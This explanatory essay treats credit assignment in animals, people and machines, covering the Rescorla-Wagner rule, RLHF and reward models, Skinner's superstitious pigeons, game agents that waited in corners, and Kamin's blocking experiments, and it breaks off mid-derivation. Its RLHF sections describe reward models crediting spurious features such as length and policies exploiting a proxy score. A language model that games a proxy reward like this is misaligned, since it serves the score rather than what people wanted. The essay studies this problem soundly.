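# How learners misidentify what human reward signals depend on

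## How a learner decides what earned a reward

Animals, people and machines tend to repeat behaviour that earns them rewards, such as food, praise or a press of an approval button. Rewards seldom come with an explanation, so the learner has to work out which part of its behaviour or situation the reward depended on, a task researchers call credit assignment. A learner can wrongly credit something that merely happened to be present. Psychologists were studying this mistake in pigeons and rats long before anyone trained a machine on human approval. It is now a practical problem for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer.

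For example, a person might ask a language model when the Suez Canal opened, get the right year, 1869, in three long, polite paragraphs, and press "approve". The answer was correct, long and polite, but the learner receives only the approval. Each of those three properties is a cue, or feature, meaning anything about a situation or a behaviour that a learner can detect and credit with a reward. If the person cared only about correctness, then length and politeness are spurious features, which accompany reward in training although the reward does not depend on them.

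Contiguity, the closeness in time between behaviour and reward, can't show the learner which of the three properties earned the reward, because all three arrived in the same answer. A learner that relies on contiguity alone may develop superstitious behaviour, repeating whatever it was doing when the reward came. The learner needs contingency, a difference in the chance of reward with and without the behaviour that is due to the behaviour itself and not to something that tends to accompany it. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and 50 of those are long, while 10 of the 40 wrong answers are long. The person approves every correct answer and no wrong one. Long answers then win approval 83% of the time and short ones 25%, so length seems to earn approval. But long and short answers do equally well among the correct ones and equally badly among the wrong ones, so the apparent effect of length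 disappears when the learner compares answers that are equally correct.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for how animals learn that a light or a tone announces food or a shock. It gives the change in the strength of one cue after one trial:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of cue i, or how much reward the learner expects because of that cue, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that strength. The salience αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, from 0 to 1. β is a learning rate, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the reward. λ is the most strength the reward can support, usually 1 when the reward comes and 0 when it does not. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all cues present on the trial, so λ − ΣV is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

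Suppose a light comes before food, with αβ = 0.2, λ = 1 and a starting strength V of zero. On the first trial the error is 1 and V rises to 0.20. On the second the error is 0.80, so V gains 0.16 and reaches 0.36. On the third V gains 0.2 × 0.64 and reaches 0.488. After ten trials V is about 0.89, and the animal learns less from each further meal because it already expects the food. If the food stops, λ drops to 0, the error becomes negative and V falls.

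The sum inside the bracket matters most for credit assignment because all the cues present share one error. Whatever one cue already predicts is no longer available to the others, which explains blocking and overshadowing, two well-known effects in conditioned animals. Sharing the error can also help the learner. If the rule runs repeatedly over the hundred answers above, with correctness and length as the two cues, it settles on a strength of 1 for correctness and 0 for length, since those values predict every approval without error. It credits length for a while first, so a learner that stops early keeps some of that mistake. If every correct answer had been long and every wrong one short, any split of the credit adding up to 1 would have predicted the approvals perfectly. Salience and past learning would then have decided the split, though neither has anything to do with the person's reasons.

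Engineers had arrived at nearly the same equation earlier. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, call the Rescorla-Wagner model "nearly identical" to the learning algorithm that Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, known as the delta rule or least mean squares. Sutton and Barto had first made this point in 1981. The algorithm changes each active input's weight by η × (target − output), where η is a single learning rate. Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) compare the two in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*. Rescorla and Wagner allow each cue its own salience, and they use one value of β for trials with the reward (originally 0.2) and another for trials without it (0.1). The equations coincide if every cue has the same salience, β is the same on every trial, and η is the product of salience and β. Hoppe and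 colleagues would rather drop the extra parameters. They argue that salience often means little more than "stands out in this context", which the learning ought to explain, so putting it in by hand is "at best unparsimonious and at worst circular".

The identity holds only for the update equation, in a network with one layer of weights and no further transformation of the output. Dawson (2008) accepts a formal equivalence between learning in networks and in animals, but shows that the two can make different predictions about a number of conditioning experiments, and attributes this to differences in the algorithms. Sutton and Barto point out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single unit, so it makes no prediction about the gap between cue and reward, which is known to matter a great deal. Their own model updates from moment to moment and keeps a fading trace of recent cues,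 so its predictions depend on how close in time the cue and reward are. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, sees the same small, error-driven adjustments in modern networks with many layers, but within architectures that go well beyond anything the conditioning theorists had in mind. The parallel is an analogy for those networks until someone derives the particular result.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

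Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed its modern form on video games and simulated robots. Those systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to grade, so the researchers trained a network to predict human judgements and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, established the procedure that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,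 treats as standard. It starts with a language model that developers have already tuned on example answers, and then proceeds as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT the number was between four and nine.
2. A person ranks them. Every ranking breaks up into preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs and a label for the one the person preferred. Nine ranked answers contain 36 such pairs.
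3. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a stand-in for human approval.
4. The language model, now in the role of policy (the rule by which it chooses words), writes fresh answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model scores two answers r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

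P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A leads by one point and 0.88 if A leads by two. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings estimates each player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. When A leads by one point, this penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make mistakes when one option is plainly better.

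The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If the score is a simple sum over features, a pair of equally polite answers therefore contains no information about politeness. What the reward model can learn about a feature depends on which answers developers paired.

In the fourth step the policy is not free to chase the score wherever it leads. Training maximises

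average score − c × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next word have moved from those of the model it started as. (The literature usually writes c as β, which has no connection with the β of conditioning.) A larger c keeps the policy closer to home. The penalty is there because the reward model is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective". Its scores come from comparisons of one sort of text, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce text of some other sort, where a high score may mean very little.

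Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components of the training that now follows a language model's initial training on bulk text, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some newer methods do without a separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. These methods rely on the same evidence about what people want, so they face the same credit-assignment problem.

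### One number for hundreds of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is a separate choice. The reward model gives its score only once, at the last token. Engineers call this kind of feedback sparse, and *SCAR* (2025), which proposes dividing the score among the tokens, calls it inherently sparse. The KL penalty does apply at every token, but it measures distance from the starting model rather than approval. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical RLHF answer at about 500 tokens. A choice between two such answers yields at most one bit of information for roughly a thousand tokens of text.

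Longer tasks involve more tokens for each reward. By Zhang's count, a solution to a hard competition problem in mathematics can exceed 30,000 tokens, and an agent that browses or edits code over many turns routinely produces 100,000 or more before receiving one reward. Some common algorithms give every token in an attempt the same advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than what the learner would do on average. A wrong step early in a failed task then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

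RLHF works despite these difficulties, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why sparse rewards succeed so well in it. Human judgements, though few, tend to be informative and accurate. The usual training algorithm also learns to predict the final score from a partial answer, so changes in the prediction serve as feedback on individual tokens. Both reasons seem right, but the second only helps identify *where* in the answer the credit belongs, not which *property* of the answer earned it. The predictor learns from the same scores as the rest of the system, so if correct answers were always long, it would be no better at telling whether correctness or length earned the reward.

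Much the same is true of methods that divide the score among individual tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reviews several of these. One uses the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each token but may not reflect what caused the score. Another uses Shapley values, from game theory, to credit each token with its average marginal contribution, but the result still depends heavily on the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates length, dividing its score more finely will still give credit for length.

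More feedback does not always help either, as Zhang shows with a small proof. In terms of the running example, suppose half of a model's readers are patient and half are in a hurry. The model writes long answers for the patient readers and short ones for the hurried readers, and every reader approves. In one possible world, all readers would approve long answers, but the patient ones would reject short answers. In another, all readers would approve short answers, but the hurried ones would reject long answers. Length helps on average in the first world and hurts in the second, yet the record of answers and approvals is identical in both. No method can tell from this record alone whether length helps or hurts on average. To find out, someone has to send readers the other kind of answer and see whether they approve.

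### Three faults

When training on human reward goes wrong, saying that the learner "picked up the wrong lesson" could describe at least three different faults.

If a person approves answers for being correct, and the correct answers also tend to be longer, the learner may conclude that length earned the approval. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, distinguish causal features, which influence the true reward, from nuisance features, which only correlate with it. They define reward misidentification as learning a reward function that does well on judgements held out from training but produces bad behaviour once a policy optimises it. Testing on held-out judgements, the usual check on a predictor, can miss this entirely because the held-out answers contain the same correlation.

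A second possibility is that the learner identifies the right feature but misreads what kind of signal the feedback is. Suppose the person approves an answer only when it is better than the model's usual answers, so approval measures improvement. As the model gets better, the person stops praising correct answers they would once have praised. A learner that treats approval as a fixed reward for correctness will take the silence as a missing reward. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, λ has dropped to 0, and the associative strength of correctness starts to fall although the person still wants correct answers.

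In the remaining case, the learner correctly identifies what the signal depends on. The person does not check the date, finds three paragraphs more convincing than one line, and approves accordingly. Approval now does depend on length, so a learner that credits length has assigned credit correctly. The problem is that what the person approves differs from what they wanted. Tien and colleagues allow for this in their causal diagram, where an unobserved term for human bias and noise affects the labels alongside the true reward.

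A long-winded model looks much the same whether it credited the wrong feature or correctly learned that people reward length. To tell which happened, researchers can shorten an answer without changing its content and show both versions to the person and the reward model. If only the reward model's score changes, it has credited the wrong feature. If the person's rating changes too, the approval itself depends on length. To test whether the learner has misread the kind of signal, researchers can present the same answer early and late in training and see whether the person's response to it shifts as the model improves. The distinction between a wrongly credited feature and a real preference matters for the repair, because more varied answers can break a coincidence between length and correctness, but if the person really does prefer length, they will only teach the learner that preference more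 accurately.

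## Superstitious behaviour in pigeons and in a game-playing program

An experimenter can test the effect of contiguity alone by giving rewards that don't depend on what the learner does. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner reported doing this with pigeons that he kept at 75% of their normal weight. For a few minutes each day, he put a bird in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds.

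Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counter-clockwise, making two or three turns between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. The sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the food began to arrive.

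Skinner's explanation was that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared. If the next meal comes soon enough, the bird will probably be doing the same thing again, and the food will strengthen the habit further. Long gaps weaken this effect, because a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal and because the bird repeats the act many times without reward. Intervals of fifteen seconds worked very well and intervals of a minute much less well, although Skinner could extend the interval to two minutes for a bird that had already formed its habit.

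One bird habitually hopped from side to side. After Skinner switched off the clock that delivered its food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. It started hopping again when the food resumed. Skinner extinguished the hop a second time, and when he restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead, as one would expect if chance determined the response. But Skinner also conceded that his procedure contained a contingency of sorts. A clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons tend to be doing 15 seconds after they eat, and later experimenters found that pigeons tend to do rather similar things at that point.

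### What the birds did between meals

If contiguity selects the response, the act that most often coincides with food should become the dominant response. It is unclear from Skinner's report whether this happened because, as Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, the report omits the number of sessions and how close in time each response came to the food.

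In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour. The birds' behaviour fell into two classes. Interim activities, such as turning in circles and flapping the wings, filled the early part of the interval and rarely coincided with food. The terminal response, almost always pecking at the wall that held the food hopper, began later, six to eight seconds after the last meal on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until the hopper appeared.

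In early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food most often followed this behaviour, not pecking. The behaviour then disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it, although on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. Bird 49 did almost nothing but keep its head in the opening for seven sessions of 64 meals each, then pecked for the first time in the eighth. No bird gave up pecking once it had started. Birds that had to peck a key to get food went through much the same sequence of behaviour between meals as birds that got food whatever they did.

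Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that a hungry pigeon already has a set of food-related behaviours, and that reward selects among them. Food makes pigeons peck, so they also come to peck when food is due, much as a dog comes to salivate at a bell that announces food. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think this explained every case. One of their birds kept its head in the food opening as a settled terminal response until they changed its schedule.

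Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments and saw very little pecking, but their birds behaved even more alike than Staddon and Simmelhag's. After eating, a typical bird circled away from the hopper, then came back to the hopper wall and stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with its breast, scratched at it and bobbed or swung its head. Skinner had listed several of these movements, including the pendulum swing, as habits of individual birds. Timberlake and Lucas suspect that he picked out whichever movement increased most in each bird and so missed the pattern the birds shared.

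They also tried to push the behaviour around with real contingencies:

- They first trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then made the food free. Accident should have preserved these frequent acts, but both declined rapidly and the usual behaviour at the wall replaced them.
- They withheld food from four birds for 12 sessions and then restarted it. Skinner's hopping bird had eventually come back with a new habit, whereas these birds went back to the old one.
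- They paid four birds for staying near the hopper. With the rate of food held constant, the birds did not consistently stay there more.
- They cancelled the next meal if a bird stood near the hopper. All four birds developed the wall behaviour anyway. It later declined in three of them, which turned to circling or to standing still off to one side, both things that other birds had done without any such rule.

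Timberlake and Lucas conclude that Skinner's explanation is wrong when free food arrives at short fixed intervals. Each of their experiments used only four birds, and they admit they cannot rule out a mixed account in which instinct starts the behaviour and accidental rewards then maintain it. They find this account unattractive because accidental rewards should make birds less alike over time, whereas they had the impression that the birds settled into the common pattern. Their argument seems fair, though it would be stronger if they had measured the convergence.

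### Whether a pigeon can tell what it caused

Pigeons sometimes bob as if bobbing produced their food. In 1978 the psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons can tell the effects of their own behaviour from coincidences. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes and repeats his procedure. A pigeon pecked at a lit key, which sometimes went dark because of a peck and sometimes went dark by itself. Two side keys then lit up. Pecking the right-hand key could earn food if the bird had caused the change, and pecking the left-hand key could earn food if it had not. Killeen's birds chose correctly 80 to 90% of the time, but they favoured whichever choice earned more food. He concluded that superstition comes from bias and not from a failure of discrimination. A bird can usually tell its own effects from coincidences, but it will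 act as though it were responsible when it can gain by doing so.

The 2023 replication used six pigeons and varied the event whose cause they had to judge. The birds did well when the key went dark, worse when the whole chamber went dark for three seconds, and little better than chance when the event was three seconds of food. Extra training did not change this order. All six birds favoured the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for, possibly because the perches made it easier to reach. They showed no bias towards answering that they had caused the event.

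Gomes-Ng and her co-authors take these results as support for Killeen, since the birds claimed responsibility only where something else, such as the position of a key, already inclined them to. The support is partial because the superstition experiments use food as the reward, and with food the birds could hardly tell what they had caused. However, birds that habitually credited themselves with free food should have answered "I did it" too often, but these birds did not. The test also came after the meal, and a pigeon has to turn away from the keys to eat, so it may have registered the cause when the food arrived and forgotten it by the time the side keys lit up.

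Skinner's basic observation still holds that regular free food produces vigorous, repetitive behaviour on which the food does not depend, and so does his view that timing matters. Killeen's birds were more likely to respond as if they had caused an event when it closely followed a peck, and Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite evidence that as few as three earned rewards can keep an animal responding after the reward becomes free. *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* shows the effect of timing in more detail in mice. The experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons, which are involved in learning from reward, whenever a mouse made one chosen movement. The first stimulations strengthened that movement, but also similar movements and whatever the mouse had done in the few seconds before. With repetition, the mice narrowed their behaviour down to the chosen movement.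 They could do so because the stimulation depended on it. Food delivered on a timer gives a pigeon no such evidence, however long the experiment runs.

Skinner's claim that chance determines which response a pigeon repeats is now poorly supported. The possible responses seem to come from the pigeon's own feeding behaviour, and how closely food follows a response plays a smaller part in determining which one it repeats.

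### The agents that waited in the corner

A game-playing program has no feeding instincts, so any pointless ritual it develops must come from its training. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) report one such ritual in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They found it while testing a learning algorithm, A2C (advantage actor-critic), on games they had designed to mislead it. A2C trains a policy, the "actor", together with a "critic" that predicts how much reward is still to come. If the outcome is better than the critic predicted, training makes the actions just taken more likely.

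In the game Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers by walking onto them. A banker disappears with the points and pays back a larger sum later. The Green Banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game's clock, Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. Red is the most profitable, earning twice as much per tick as Green.

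Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points, and all five learned the same routine. The agent collected the coins, invested with the Green Banker, ran to the far right of the board and waited in the top or bottom corner, depending on the agent. When the banker reappeared, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to its corner. It would have earned more by standing next to the banker. The routine still averaged 69.6 points, more than five of six planning programs that could simulate the game in advance. Those five each averaged less than 18 points, and the best program averaged 190.

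The record of training helps to explain the odd choice. At first the agents moved at random, ran into all three bankers and scored fairly well. But investing deducts points immediately and the payout comes only later, so the agents learned to avoid the bankers, first Blue, then Red and finally Green, and their scores fell. They then rediscovered only Green, the banker with the shortest delay. The run to the corner took about as long as Green's 30 ticks, so the payout tended to arrive as the agent got there. The researchers suppose that an agent once wandered off after investing, happened to be in that spot when the points came in, and credited them to both the investment and the spot. The agent had to keep investing to get the payout, but going to the spot made no difference to it, so there was little to remove that habit from the routine.

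Bontrager and colleagues compare this with Skinner's pigeons. His theory fits the agents better than the birds in one respect. When the researchers repeated the training, the agents settled on a different spot, as expected if the behaviour arose by accident, whereas pigeons given free food turned out to behave alike. However, Skinner's food did not depend on anything the bird did, while the agents' payout did depend on investing. The agents learned this correctly but mistakenly credited an extra feature as well.

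It is also possible that the walk was useful. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to time the gap between two flashes and then wait equally long before looking at a target. Agents with a built-in memory kept their gaze still and timed the gap internally. Agents without one also learned the task, though less accurately. After the first flash, they moved their gaze along a fixed path, so its position at the second flash showed how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues note that rats trained to time an interval have also developed stereotyped movements during it.

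The Invest agents may have used the board as a clock in the same way. Bontrager and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that on a larger board the agents might have found places that matched the other bankers' longer delays. The algorithm's settings make this more plausible. Each update covered only five steps of play, so a payout 30 ticks away could affect the decision to invest only through the critic's predictions for the moments in between. If an agent always walks the same route, the critic can use its position to predict how many ticks remain until the payout. If so, the walk helped the agent learn that investing pays, and only later became a waste of time. Researchers could test this by adding a visible countdown to the screen. If the walk is a clock, agents trained with a countdown should wait beside the banker instead. If the agents simply learned to go where they happened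 to be when a payout arrived, they should still end up in arbitrary spots.

### How an unchanging reward creates a preference

Skinner's loop can appear in a learner far simpler than a pigeon. Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, and receives a reward of 1 whichever it takes. It keeps a score for each action, θ_A and θ_B, and chooses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores for actions in place of scores for answers. This is known as a softmax policy. The standard "policy gradient" method of training raises the score of the action just taken and lowers the other by the same amount. With learning rate η and reward r, that amount is η r (1 − p) after A and η r p after B. The gap between the scores, θ_A − θ_B, therefore grows by 2ηr(1 − p) after A and shrinks by 2ηrp after B. The policy takes A with probability p and B with probability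 1 − p, so the expected change in the gap is

p × 2ηr(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2ηrp = 0

The average update is zero, as it should be, since neither action is better. But the learner updates after each action, so it never receives the average update. If p starts at 0.50 and η is 0.5, taking A widens the gap by 0.5 and raises p to 0.62. A second A raises p to 0.71 and a third to 0.76. If B comes up second instead, p falls from 0.62 to 0.47. The policy wanders with no overall direction, and it can linger near either extreme, because a policy that takes A 95% of the time tries B only about once in 20 choices. Each reward makes the action just taken more likely. For this policy, that follows from the arithmetic, but Skinner's view that the same thing happened in pigeons is disputed.

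The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that updates depend on r − b. If b equals the average reward, which here is 1, then r − b is always zero and the drift stops. This difference is a prediction error, like the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so a learner that fully expects its reward credits nothing to its latest action. When actions do differ in value, subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, because a constant amount of reward contributes nothing to that update, as the calculation above shows.

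But the learner first has to discover the average reward. Suppose the baseline starts at 0 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap after every reward, as the strength of the light did in the Rescorla-Wagner example. The errors shrink in the same way and add up to 5, so the policy receives five full rewards' worth of accidental credit before the drift dies out. After that, the baseline prevents new accidental preferences, but nothing pushes p back to 0.50. This may be part of why the Invest agents kept their corners even though A2C's critic serves as a baseline. Once the critic had learned to expect the payout along the usual route, only the time lost in walking back counted against that route.

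The level of the baseline matters too. If b were 2 in the example, every reward would fall below the baseline, and taking A once would lower its probability from 0.50 to 0.38. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call a learner with a low baseline "committal", because it tends to repeat whatever it has just done, and one with a high baseline "non-committal". They tested both on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that took the worthless action about 88% of the time. Their training method, natural policy gradient, takes larger steps after rare actions. They set one baseline half a point above the value that minimises noise in the updates and the other half a point below it, so that both produced equally noisy updates. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7, while every run with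 the higher baseline found the best action. Every run that used the policy's current average reward as the baseline also found it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports a matching theoretical result, that an average-reward baseline can guarantee that this method reaches the best policy.

A baseline shows whether an outcome was better than usual, but not which of the preceding actions made it so. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that only one kind of method among those tested could distinguish success due to skill from success due to luck. It credits an action according to whether a different action would have changed the likely outcomes. In Invest, this method would credit the investment for the payout, since there is no payout without it, and give the corner no credit for it.

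### People who credit the button they pressed

People make a similar mistake even when they are told what the reward depends on. In *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations*, Shahar, Moran and colleagues (2019) had 769 volunteers aged 14 to 24 choose between pairs of abstract pictures to win play money. The chance of winning depended on the picture. Each picture appeared on the left or right at random, and participants chose it by pressing the key on that side, so the key itself did not affect the reward.

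Participants still credited the key they had pressed. When the next trial offered a different pair of pictures, they were 4.07% more likely to press the same key after a win than after no win. When the same pair returned, a win raised the probability of choosing the same picture by 37.26% if it was still assigned to the same key, but by only 21.39% if it had switched sides. Shahar and colleagues predicted participants' choices better with a model that gave the keys and the pictures separate values.

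The participants might have misunderstood the task. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* by telling some participants a story in which a wizard buys leaves for his potion and cares only about their colour, while the wind blows them to the left or right at random. All participants had to get a perfect score on a comprehension quiz before starting. When new colours were on offer, people who had heard the story still chose the same side again 47% of the time after a win and 44% after a loss, compared with 48% and 43% for people who had not heard it. Both sides were rewarded equally on average, but people gradually came to favour whichever side had been rewarded more by chance, much as the two-action policy does.

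The effect is small, but participants who relied more on location chose the better option less often and earned smaller bonuses. It also extends beyond hands and places, since people credited colour when only location mattered. Ben-Artzi and colleagues tested 158 people on three consecutive days, for 600 trials in all, and practice did not reduce the influence of the irrelevant side, which was at least as strong on the third day as on the first. The influence was weaker in people with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information such as the instructions in mind while doing something else.

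## Blocking and overshadowing in conditioned animals

In the game about the wizard's leaves, every win came with both a colour and a side of the screen, and players gave some credit to each. The best-known evidence on how cues compete for credit comes from rats that learned to expect electric shocks rather than food, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule applies to both outcomes.

### Kamin's rats

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Leon Kamin (1967) taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. Once they pressed steadily, he turned on a three-minute signal four times a day and gave the rat a half-second shock as the signal ended. The signal was an 80-decibel hissing noise, a lamp in the otherwise dark box, or both together.

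A rat that fears a signal stops pressing while the signal lasts. Kamin therefore measured fear by a suppression ratio, B / (A + B), where B is the number of presses during the signal and A is the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. Each group had 8 to 20 rats, and in the final test they were given the light alone, without shock.

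| First phase | Second phase | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 trials, noise and light | 0.05 |
| 16 trials, noise | 8 trials, noise and light | 0.45 |
| 8 trials, noise and light | 16 trials, noise | 0.25 |
| 24 trials, noise | None | 0.44 |
| 8 trials, noise, strong shock | 8 trials, noise and light, strong shock | 0.36 |
| 16 trials, noise | 8 trials, noise and light, strong shock | 0.14 |

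Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that already feared the noise before the light was added pressed nearly as usual, although the light had come before the same number of shocks. They behaved like rats that had never seen the light before the test. This effect is called blocking, and contiguity can't explain it, because the light was equally close in time to the shock in both groups.

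To test whether too many shocks or too much noise could explain the blocking, Kamin gave another group of rats the same trials in reverse order. These rats feared the light more (0.25) than the blocked rats did, even though they had last seen it four days earlier and the delay itself weakens the response. He also swapped the two cues and found that a light the rats already feared blocked learning about the noise.

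Kamin's rats noticed the light when he added it to the noise, contrary to his first guess that the noise held their attention too firmly. Of 153 rats that had already had 16 noise trials, 106 showed less fear when the light was first added and only 17 showed more. The median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before the shock arrived. When Kamin stopped giving shocks as soon as he added the light, the ratio reached 0.31 by the second trial, compared with 0.02 in rats that heard the noise alone without shock. Rats could evidently use the light very quickly if it predicted something the noise did not.

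If the rats ignored the light because the shock was already predictable, changing the shock should make them learn about the light. The last two rows of the table test this prediction. When Kamin raised the current from 1 to 4 milliamperes as he added the light, blocking almost disappeared. Rats that had received the stronger shock throughout still showed blocking, so the shock's strength alone was not responsible. Rats also learned about the light when an unexpected second shock shortly followed the usual one. Kamin concluded that a shock produces learning only if it "surprises" the animal, and Rescorla and Wagner expressed that surprise as λ − ΣV.

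### How the rule divides the credit

Suppose the first phase continues until the noise has a strength of 1. When the light is added, ΣV is 1 + 0, so the error is zero and neither strength changes, however many trials follow. Kamin gave one group 24 noise-and-light trials instead of 8, and the ratio to the light was still 0.45.

If the first phase stops when the noise has reached 0.6, an error of 0.4 remains. Two equally salient cues gain the same amount on every trial, so each gains 0.2. The noise ends at 0.8 and the light at 0.2. Without a first phase, each would have ended at 0.5. Kamin tested a shortened first phase in a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*. After four noise trials, the suppression ratio to the light was 0.26, between the 0.05 seen without blocking and the 0.45 seen with full blocking.

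The rule also predicts unblocking, because a stronger shock supports more associative strength. If λ rises from 1 to 1.6 when the light appears, the new error is 0.6, and each cue gains 0.3. These numbers predict the order of the groups but not their suppression ratios, since the rule does not specify how much strength it takes to stop a rat from pressing.

Overshadowing does not require a first phase of training with one cue alone. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had found that when dogs were trained with a weak cue and a strong one together, the weak cue often produced no response by itself. Kamin suspected that some of Pavlov's dogs had met the strong cue in earlier experiments, so he repeated the test with untrained rats and turned the noise down to 50 decibels. After eight trials with both cues, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. The same noise produced plenty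 of fear in rats trained with it alone.

Under the rule, two cues that start from zero keep their strengths in the same proportion as their saliences. If αβ is 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the noise, a ratio of 3 to 1, the first trial brings their strengths to 0.30 and 0.10. That leaves an error of 0.60, so the second trial adds 0.18 and 0.06, for totals of 0.48 and 0.16. As the sum approaches 1, the light approaches 0.75 and the noise 0.25.

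Kamin thought overshadowing was blocking within a single phase of training. Rats trained with the light alone had stopped pressing by the fifth trial, before the faint noise had much effect on rats trained with the noise alone. If the same happens when the cues appear together, rats learn about the light before they learn much about the noise, and the light then blocks further learning about the noise. To test this, he used the strong shock, which makes rats learn about either cue within a few trials. Overshadowing vanished, and the rats feared both cues almost completely. According to the rule, the split should still be 3 to 1, but a quarter of a larger λ might be enough to stop a rat from pressing, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation.

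Other findings are harder to reconcile with the rule. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing diminished with extended training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials or weaker contingencies. Under the rule, more training should bring the strengths closer to 0.75 and 0.25 rather than make them more equal.

### Shocks that come without the signal

The competitor need not be another signal. It can be the box in which the animal sits, as an experiment by Rescorla suggests.

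Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, played rats a two-minute tone 12 times in each of five sessions. (A CS, or conditioned stimulus, is a signal such as the tone.) One group received 12 shocks per session at random times, whether or not the tone was on. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tone, which left an average of 2.4 per session. A third group received 2.4 shocks per session at random times. Afterwards, only the second group stopped pressing the lever when they heard the tone. The first group had learned no measurable fear of the tone, even though they had received just as many shocks during it.

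Rescorla then varied both probabilities in 80 rats, with the chance of shock in a two-minute period ranging from 0 to 40%. Fear increased with the chance of shock during the tone and decreased with the chance of shock in its absence. Rats showed little or no fear when the two were equal. Rats with a 10% chance of shock during the tone and none otherwise feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 40% chance at all times, although they had received far fewer shocks during the tone.

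The Rescorla-Wagner rule reproduces this pattern if the box counts as a cue that is always present. Let p be the chance of shock in a period with the tone and q the chance in a period without it. Between tones the box is the only cue, so its strength settles around q. During tones, the strengths of box and tone together settle around p. The tone is left with

V(tone) = p − q

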